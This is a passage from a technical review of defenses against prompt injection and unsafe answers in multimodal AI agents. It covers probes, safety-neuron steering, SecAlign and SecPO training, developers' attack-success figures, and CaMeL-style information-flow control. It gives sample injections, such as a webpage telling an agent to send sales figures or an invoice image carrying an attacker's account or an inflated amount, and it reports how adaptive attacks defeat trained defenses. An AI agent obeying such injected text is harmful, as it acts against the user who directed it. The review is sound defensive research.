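| Model | Unsafe responses on SIUO, before → after | Unsafe responses on FigStep, before → after |
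|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 28.6% → 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.5% → 24.7% | 20.2% → 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.9% → 20.1% | 22.8% → 0.4% |

The models still gave helpful answers rather than simply refusing everything. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. Scores on MME, a benchmark of general ability, barely changed for that model and fell by about 1% for Gemma-3-12B.

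The calculation of the direction $v$ includes activations from images, and the later adjustment also used images, so the direction did not come from text alone. On Gemma-3-12B, the original direction reduced unsafe answers more than the adjusted one did, but it lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general questions about images, from 62.8 to 56.0. With the adjusted direction, the score was 62.3, although the harmless training examples came from MM-Vet.

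Yu and colleagues looked for individual neurons involved in safety. For text, images and audio separately, they selected the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most when the model processed harmful requests, then excluded any that were also in the top 3% for harmless requests. They kept only the neurons that remained for all three kinds of input.

Switching off these shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 29.1% to 45.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.4%. The model's general ability barely changed. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations would be, because it shows that the neurons affect the model's behaviour.

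They then tripled the activations of the shared neurons and tested the model on video, which they had not used to find the neurons. On Video-SafetyBench, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 30.6% to 13.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 22.7% for VITA-1.5, another open model. As with OmniGuard, video is less different from the earlier data than it seems, because that data included images. The over-refusal test used benign prompts from OKTest, a text benchmark, so it doesn't show how often tripling the activations would make a model refuse harmless videos.

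### Problems found on older models

Two studies of models from 2023 and 2024 found problems with relying on text-based safety training for images. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models may have the same problems.

Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, took AurA, a method for reducing toxic output in text models, and applied it to the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. AurA measures how well each neuron's activation separates toxic from harmless examples, as an AUROC $a$. It then multiplies the activation of any neuron with $a$ above 0.5 by

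$$\lambda = 2(1 - a)$$

The multiplier therefore halves the output of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 and switches off a neuron that separates the examples perfectly. Wang and colleagues compared their own multipliers, calculated from images paired with text, with multipliers calculated from text alone.

| Measure | Multipliers from text | Multipliers from images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 6% | 6% |
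| Responses under 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Median response length | 23 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Share of the original MM-Vet score kept | 78.7% | 92.9% |

The original model gave harmful responses about 45% of the time in the main experiments, so the text-based multipliers reduced harm on image requests. But they also cut many answers short and made the model less useful. The low harm rate may be partly due to very short answers, which have less room for harmful content.

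In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) tested whether the safety training of four open models, two versions each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, still worked when the key harmful words of a request appeared in an image. All four refused less often than when they received the request as text, and the drop was largest for medical requests. Downer and colleagues suggest that these models, which join a separately trained image encoder to a language model, don't align image and text representations well enough.

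The comparison also changed more than the kind of input. The models had to combine a text containing placeholders with a numbered list in an image, which they often failed to do even when the request was harmless. Downer and colleagues also summarised requests longer than 200 characters. They report that refusals fell even among the requests the models understood, but the shorter wording may have contributed to that fall. However, people checked 80 cases and found that a quarter still had some of the harmful wording in the text, which may have made those requests easier to refuse.

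### Harmful content and injected instructions

A safety classifier can often work from the content alone, because a hateful message or a request for malware is usually harmful wherever it appears. An injection detector also needs information about where the content came from and what the user wanted. For example, "Send the latest sales figures to Maria" is an ordinary request when the user types it, but an attack if a stranger has placed it on a webpage that the user only wanted summarised.

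Suppose a test set contains many such sentences, each once as the user's request and once as an attack in a tool output. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give both copies the same score, so its AUROC on these pairs is exactly 0.5. Better transfer to images or audio would not change that.

Running the detector only on tool outputs partly solves this problem, because the software already knows that the user didn't write them. But some instructions in tool outputs are legitimate. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". They divide inputs into those whose instructions conflict with the user's task, those whose instructions support it, and those with no instructions.

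Their detector measures the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. For token $i$ of the tool output $x$ and token $j$ of the user's request $s$, it records the attention at every layer and head as a list $z_{i,j}$. The simpler of two versions averages these lists over all pairs of tokens and passes the result to a classifier:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{i,j}$$

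The same tool output can get a different label when the user's request changes. Attention to the request tends to be weaker when a tool output contains instructions that conflict with it. Jia and colleagues report that their detector greatly outperforms earlier ones and that training with three classes works better than merging the two harmless classes. GPT-4o generated the text in their benchmark, so the benchmark's supporting and conflicting instructions may be easier to tell apart than real ones. Image patches also have attention values, so a developer could try the same calculation on screenshots.

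Harmful content and prompt injections overlap, since many attackers want the agent to do something harmful. But in Fomin's tests, the general safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged only 27.4% of the indirect injections, which were all in text. It would probably miss most injections in images too, even if it worked as well on images as on text.

Harmfulness can also depend on more than one input, as in SIUO. After Xiao and colleagues' correction, the models still gave unsafe answers to 20% to 25% of SIUO requests, compared with 0.4% to 8.2% for FigStep. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but I expect safety signals from text to carry over best when a single input is enough to show the danger. Injection is therefore a hard case, because whether an instruction is an injection depends on what the user asked for.

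### How models represent the source of a passage

Transfer might still work if models also represented the source of each passage similarly for text and images. A detector could then read both the content and its source from the activations. Chat models receive tags that mark whether a passage comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself, so their activations should contain some information about source.

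To measure this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained linear probes to identify the role of a passage from the model's activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's answer and the model's private reasoning. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could only learn the effect of the tags.

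They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening on the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave passages of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where the probability of the user role was only 2%. Results on other models were similar for text written like a user's message but tagged as a tool output, with the probability of the user role between 79% and 88% on three of them.

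Models do represent roles, but largely according to how a passage is written. An injection written like a user's message will look much like one in the activations, so these probes are of limited use for identifying where text came from. But the text's real source is available to the software, so a detector could flag any tool output that the model represents as a user message. In 1,000 agent trials, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest probability of the user role to 70% in the group with the highest.

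A related probe has had only moderate success as a detector. Gupta and Tembey adapted the method to measure how much untrusted text resembles a system prompt. The overall AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.770 on Gemma-4-26B. On attacks that succeeded, it was 0.822 and 0.802 respectively, below Attention Tracker on both models. Gupta and Tembey describe their adaptation as exploratory, and a version that measured resemblance to a user's message, as Ye and colleagues did, might do better.

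These role experiments used text, so it's unclear whether a model would attribute words in a screenshot to the user as readily. It might not, since Qwen3-VL-8B followed some injected commands far less often in page images than in text versions of the same documents. Weaker role confusion could explain the difference, and running role probes on both versions could test this.

### No convincing direct test on injections

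No study discussed here shows that a detector trained only on text injections works on images or audio without retraining. The closest test is the web-agent experiment by Li, Fan and Zhuang. Their text-trained probe scored about chance on screenshot banners, but it had learned little about injections even in text. The successful screenshot detectors, including the one in *BrowseSafe++*, were trained on images.

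No one has tested whether a probe trained on text can detect injections in audio, though a test would be fairly easy to run. Zhu and colleagues produced a spoken benchmark by passing an existing text benchmark through speech synthesis. A tester could convert AgentDojo tool outputs to speech in the same way, both with and without injections, then play them to a multimodal model and see whether a probe trained only on the written versions can tell them apart.

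## Models trained to ignore injected instructions, and limits on what an agent may do

Developers can also protect an agent without a detector, either by training its model to ignore instructions in untrusted material or by limiting what the agent may do after reading such material. Neither defence has to recognise an attack, so either might work on a screenshot even if developers designed it only for text.

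### Separate messages for instructions and data

In *StruQ* (2025), Chen, Piet and colleagues gave untrusted material its own type of message. The agent's software puts the user's request in a message labelled "user" and a fetched webpage in another labelled "input". A library joins the messages into one sequence with special markers between them and prevents text inside a message from forging those markers. The developers also fine-tune the model on simulated injections to teach it what the labels mean.

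*SecAlign* (2024) does this with pairs of answers. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the input message contains the word "omelette". The training software adds an unrelated question to the input, such as one about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Training compares the probability of each answer $y$ with its probability under the original model:

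$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It then minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the injected input, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model in training stays to the original. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to write the recipe and less likely to write about yoga. The training uses only text, and *SecAlign* leaves injections in images and speech to future work.

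### Training on general text and testing on agents

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign's training data always placed the simulated injection at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's request.

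Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. This change alone raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also takes its preferred and rejected answers from the model being trained. The share of completed tasks was 15.5% when the answers came from an older OpenAI model and 57.7% when they came from GPT-5. With GPT-5's answers, the trained model also followed more injections.

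| Measure, Llama-3.3-70B | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP web tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP attacks that diverted the agent | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP attacks that reached their goal | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

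The training examples were general requests with no tool calls or webpages, so the protection carried over to new kinds of text. The WASP results are less precise than they look. The percentages fit a set of 84 attacks, in which case the number that reached their goal fell from two to none. The jump in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls. On three other models, the share of tasks completed fell by one or two points.

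Training a model to ignore instructions in data can make it better at working with text that contains them. In a test where models had to reword commands without carrying them out, Meta-SecAlign did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

### The same training against adaptive attacks

Those attacks were fixed texts. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, with the open model Qwen3.6-27B as the agent. The attacker succeeded in 65 cases (81.3%) against the original model and 63 (78.8%) against the Meta-SecAlign version. The training had protected the model from the fixed attacks but gave it almost no protection against an attacker allowed this many attempts.

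They attribute part of this to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss compares the model being trained with the original model given the same injected input, and the original tends to follow the injection. Suppose the original is 1,000 times as likely to write about yoga, as the injection instructs, as to write the requested recipe. A trained model that was still ten times as likely to write about yoga would count as a hundredfold improvement. SecPO instead gives the original model the clean input, for which it would almost certainly write the recipe. The trained model then matches the reference only if it behaves as though the injection were absent.

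SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. One model proposes eight versions of an injection, a judge scores how far the model in training followed each, and the strongest version becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, the training uses the strongest of the 240 versions. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran this search on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. The search took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

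| Measure, Qwen3.6-27B | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, success within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

DTaP is a benchmark of complex agent tasks with strong fixed attacks. In one task, the user wants a diagnosis and the injected text asks for a wrong but plausible one. Across 481 cases in which the injection resembled the user's task this closely, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. AgentDyn includes tasks in which the agent must change its next action based on what it reads. SecPO completed as many of these as the original model, so it had not simply learned to ignore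 tool outputs.

The 800-attempt attack searched differently from the attack used in training, but in both, a language model rewrites the injection after each failure. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning is a more independent test. Given ten attempts per case on simple instruction-following tasks, it succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% of the time against SecPO. All the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after each tool output, a separate defence that probably helped every version. Chen, Peng and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they act.

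### Text-trained models and injections in images

Qwen3.6-27B also accepts images, so the same models can test whether the defences carry over to images. Both defended versions had learned only from text injections. The test used the adaptive attacks with written instructions from *Repeat-After-Me*. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues state that these attacks succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version, while Chen, Peng and colleagues report that the SecPO version was secure against them.

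This is better evidence of transfer from text to images than any detector experiment provides, but the developers ran the test themselves, on one model. The attacks contained legible words, so the result doesn't cover pixel changes such as WebInject's.

A plausible explanation is that the training ties the rule to the type of message. An "input" message can contain images as well as text, and a model that has learned to obey nothing in that message does not have to distinguish between them. Meta-SecAlign's failure shows that labelling a message as input is not enough if the model has only learned to ignore stock phrases. Ye and colleagues' role probes, which responded more to style than to tags, suggest a similar weakness.

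This kind of training also depends on the software applying the right label. If an agent put a screenshot in the user's message, the model would have no signal that the screenshot was untrusted. And the training assumes that the model should never obey untrusted content, so it doesn't allow for tools that return legitimate instructions.

### Developers' results by surface

Large developers now train their models against injections and publish attack success rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists separate rates for each surface, and VentureBeat reported several of them. Anthropic has also published browser results for the older Claude Opus 4.5, with and without added safeguards.

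| Model and surface | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | No | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Yes | 1.4% of attacks |

The same model resisted every attack in the coding environment but failed most of the time when operating a computer. Part of the gap may come from images, since an agent that operates a computer relies heavily on screenshots. But the coding environment was constrained, the computer-use figures come from runs with extended reasoning, and the attacker's opportunities probably differed too. Measuring how much the images contribute would require giving the same model the same task and injection, once as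 text and once as a screenshot.

The browser rates can't be compared directly with the computer-use rates, because they give the share of all attacks that worked, while the computer-use rates give the chance that at least one of several attempts worked. An 8.0% share could come from a few environments where attacks often worked or from many where they occasionally did. The safeguards mattered a great deal in the browser, though an earlier set had cut the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

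Newer models resist injection much better. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's largest gains in agentic safety were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the card, that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

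Many developers also use a test by the security company Gray Swan that draws its attacks from public competitions. According to a passage of the Opus 5 card reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

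OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, with OpenAI's safeguards on. It gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, not 20.0%, so the two companies probably used different attacks or settings, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI's figure also combines coding, computer use and tool use, so good results on text could hide a weakness on screenshots.

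In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, much as SecPO trains on attacks found by a search. The Gray Swan result is more informative, because a model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with.

Anthropic also runs probes alongside the model to detect injections. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attack success falls to about zero when the company combines Opus 5's training with these probes and with Auto Mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. That figure is for all three layers together, so it doesn't show how many attacks the probes catch or whether they work as well on screenshots as on text.

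All these rates come from the developers, even where an outside company supplied the attacks. None of them guarantees how a model will respond to a new attack.

### An invoice in a picture

System design can provide a limited guarantee. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.

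Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, which arrived by email as a picture. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, open the attachment, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. The second reads the picture and fills in those two values. It has no tools, so an instruction in the picture can't make it send or delete anything.

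Ordinary software runs the program and records the source of every value. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the developer's rules. One rule might allow payments only to an account that the user typed in or had already saved. The account number in the picture came from the supplier's email, so the payment goes through only if the number matches a saved one or the user approves it.

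*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, develops the same idea with labels from an older branch of computer security. Each piece of data $x$ has an integrity label $I(x)$, which is 1 if the source is trusted and 0 if it isn't, and a set $R(x)$ of people who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces of data into a result $y$, the software computes

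$$I(y) = \min_i I(x_i), \qquad R(y) = \bigcap_i R(x_i)$$

A result built from several inputs is only as trusted as the least trusted input, and only people allowed to read all the inputs may read it. A payment reference that combines the user's customer number with text from the invoice is therefore untrusted. The label listing permitted readers would have helped in the GitHub case. Text based on a private repository keeps that repository's list of readers, so the software would refuse to publish it in a public one, whatever instructions the planted issue contained.

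If a developer marked everything an agent produces after reading one untrusted email as untrusted, the agent could do very little. Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, therefore stores untrusted content in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, so the model's decisions remain trusted.

None of these rules depends on wording or format. The software gives the invoice the same label whether it arrives as a picture, a PDF or a recorded message, and needs no OCR to do so. This follows from the design rather than from tests on images, since both papers evaluated their systems on AgentDojo, where every tool output is text.

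The guarantee reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Someone also has to write the rules and label the sources correctly. Each rule that requires the user's approval adds an interruption, which users may switch off with an option like "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop.

### Passing on only the fields the agent needs

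*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) applies a looser version of this separation. Before a tool runs, the model specifies which data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. For the invoice, it might specify a positive amount and a date written as year, month and day, a format with no room for an instruction. After the tool returns, a model extracts only those values, and the agent never reads the rest.

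This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. A second step therefore gives the model the tool output on its own and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model has to remove whatever prompted the call. This step effectively acts as a detector, much like known-answer detection.

The next table shows both steps together on AgentDojo, against the strongest of three fixed attacks.

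| Model | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after | Attacks that succeeded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% → 48.45% | 26.45% → 0.53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.48% → 28.87% | 22.23% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% → 45.36% | 29.82% → 0.11% |

The number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed fell by nearly half, often because the second step misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. Extraction alone reduced task completion much less. When the extracting model could also read the whole conversation, Qwen completed 72.16% of tasks, and attacks succeeded about 0.9% of the time, averaged across the three types.

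The security figures are less certain than CaMeL's guarantee because the model that does the extraction and checks the format also reads the attacker's text. An attacker who adapted to the defence could try to get an instruction copied into a free-text field, which Yu, Cheng and Liu did not test. Checking dates, amounts and addresses with ordinary code would partly reduce this risk with little extra work.

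### False values and plans that depend on untrusted content

Limits on actions leave some attacks untouched, as the invoice example shows.

| What the attacker puts in the picture | Result under a fixed plan with source labels |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's email | No effect, because the program has no such step |
| The attacker's account number | Stopped if a rule restricts who may receive payments |
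| An inflated amount | Paid, unless a rule also limits or checks the amount |

Yu, Cheng and Liu acknowledge the same problem in their method. If the agent looks up a doctor's email address and finds the attacker's instead, the address still has the right format and the agent still calls the tool the user wanted. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised tool call, so a near-zero attack rate there is little evidence that a defence stops false values. The false prices and mislabelled form fields that defeated the text detectors would also pass through tool-result parsing. Source labels at least let a developer require a second source for the values that matter most, such as a payee's account.

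Tasks are harder to secure when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. An agent can't fully plan "Do what my manager asks in her last email" until it has opened the email, or "fix the open issues in this repository" until it has read the issues. CaMeL's planning model can't write the steps for such tasks in advance, and if the developer lets it read the email first, the guarantee no longer covers the steps that the email suggested. The developer can still restrict which tools the task may use, or ask the user to approve the plan once the agent has read the message.

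Agents that work from screenshots face this difficulty at almost every step. They must check the page to see where a button is, whether a pop-up has covered it and what the last click did, so untrusted content influences each action even in a routine purchase. A program written in advance can specify the shop, the product and the maximum price, but it can't easily specify the clicks. To protect the clicks, the operator still depends on a model that ignores instructions on the page or a detector that recognises them.
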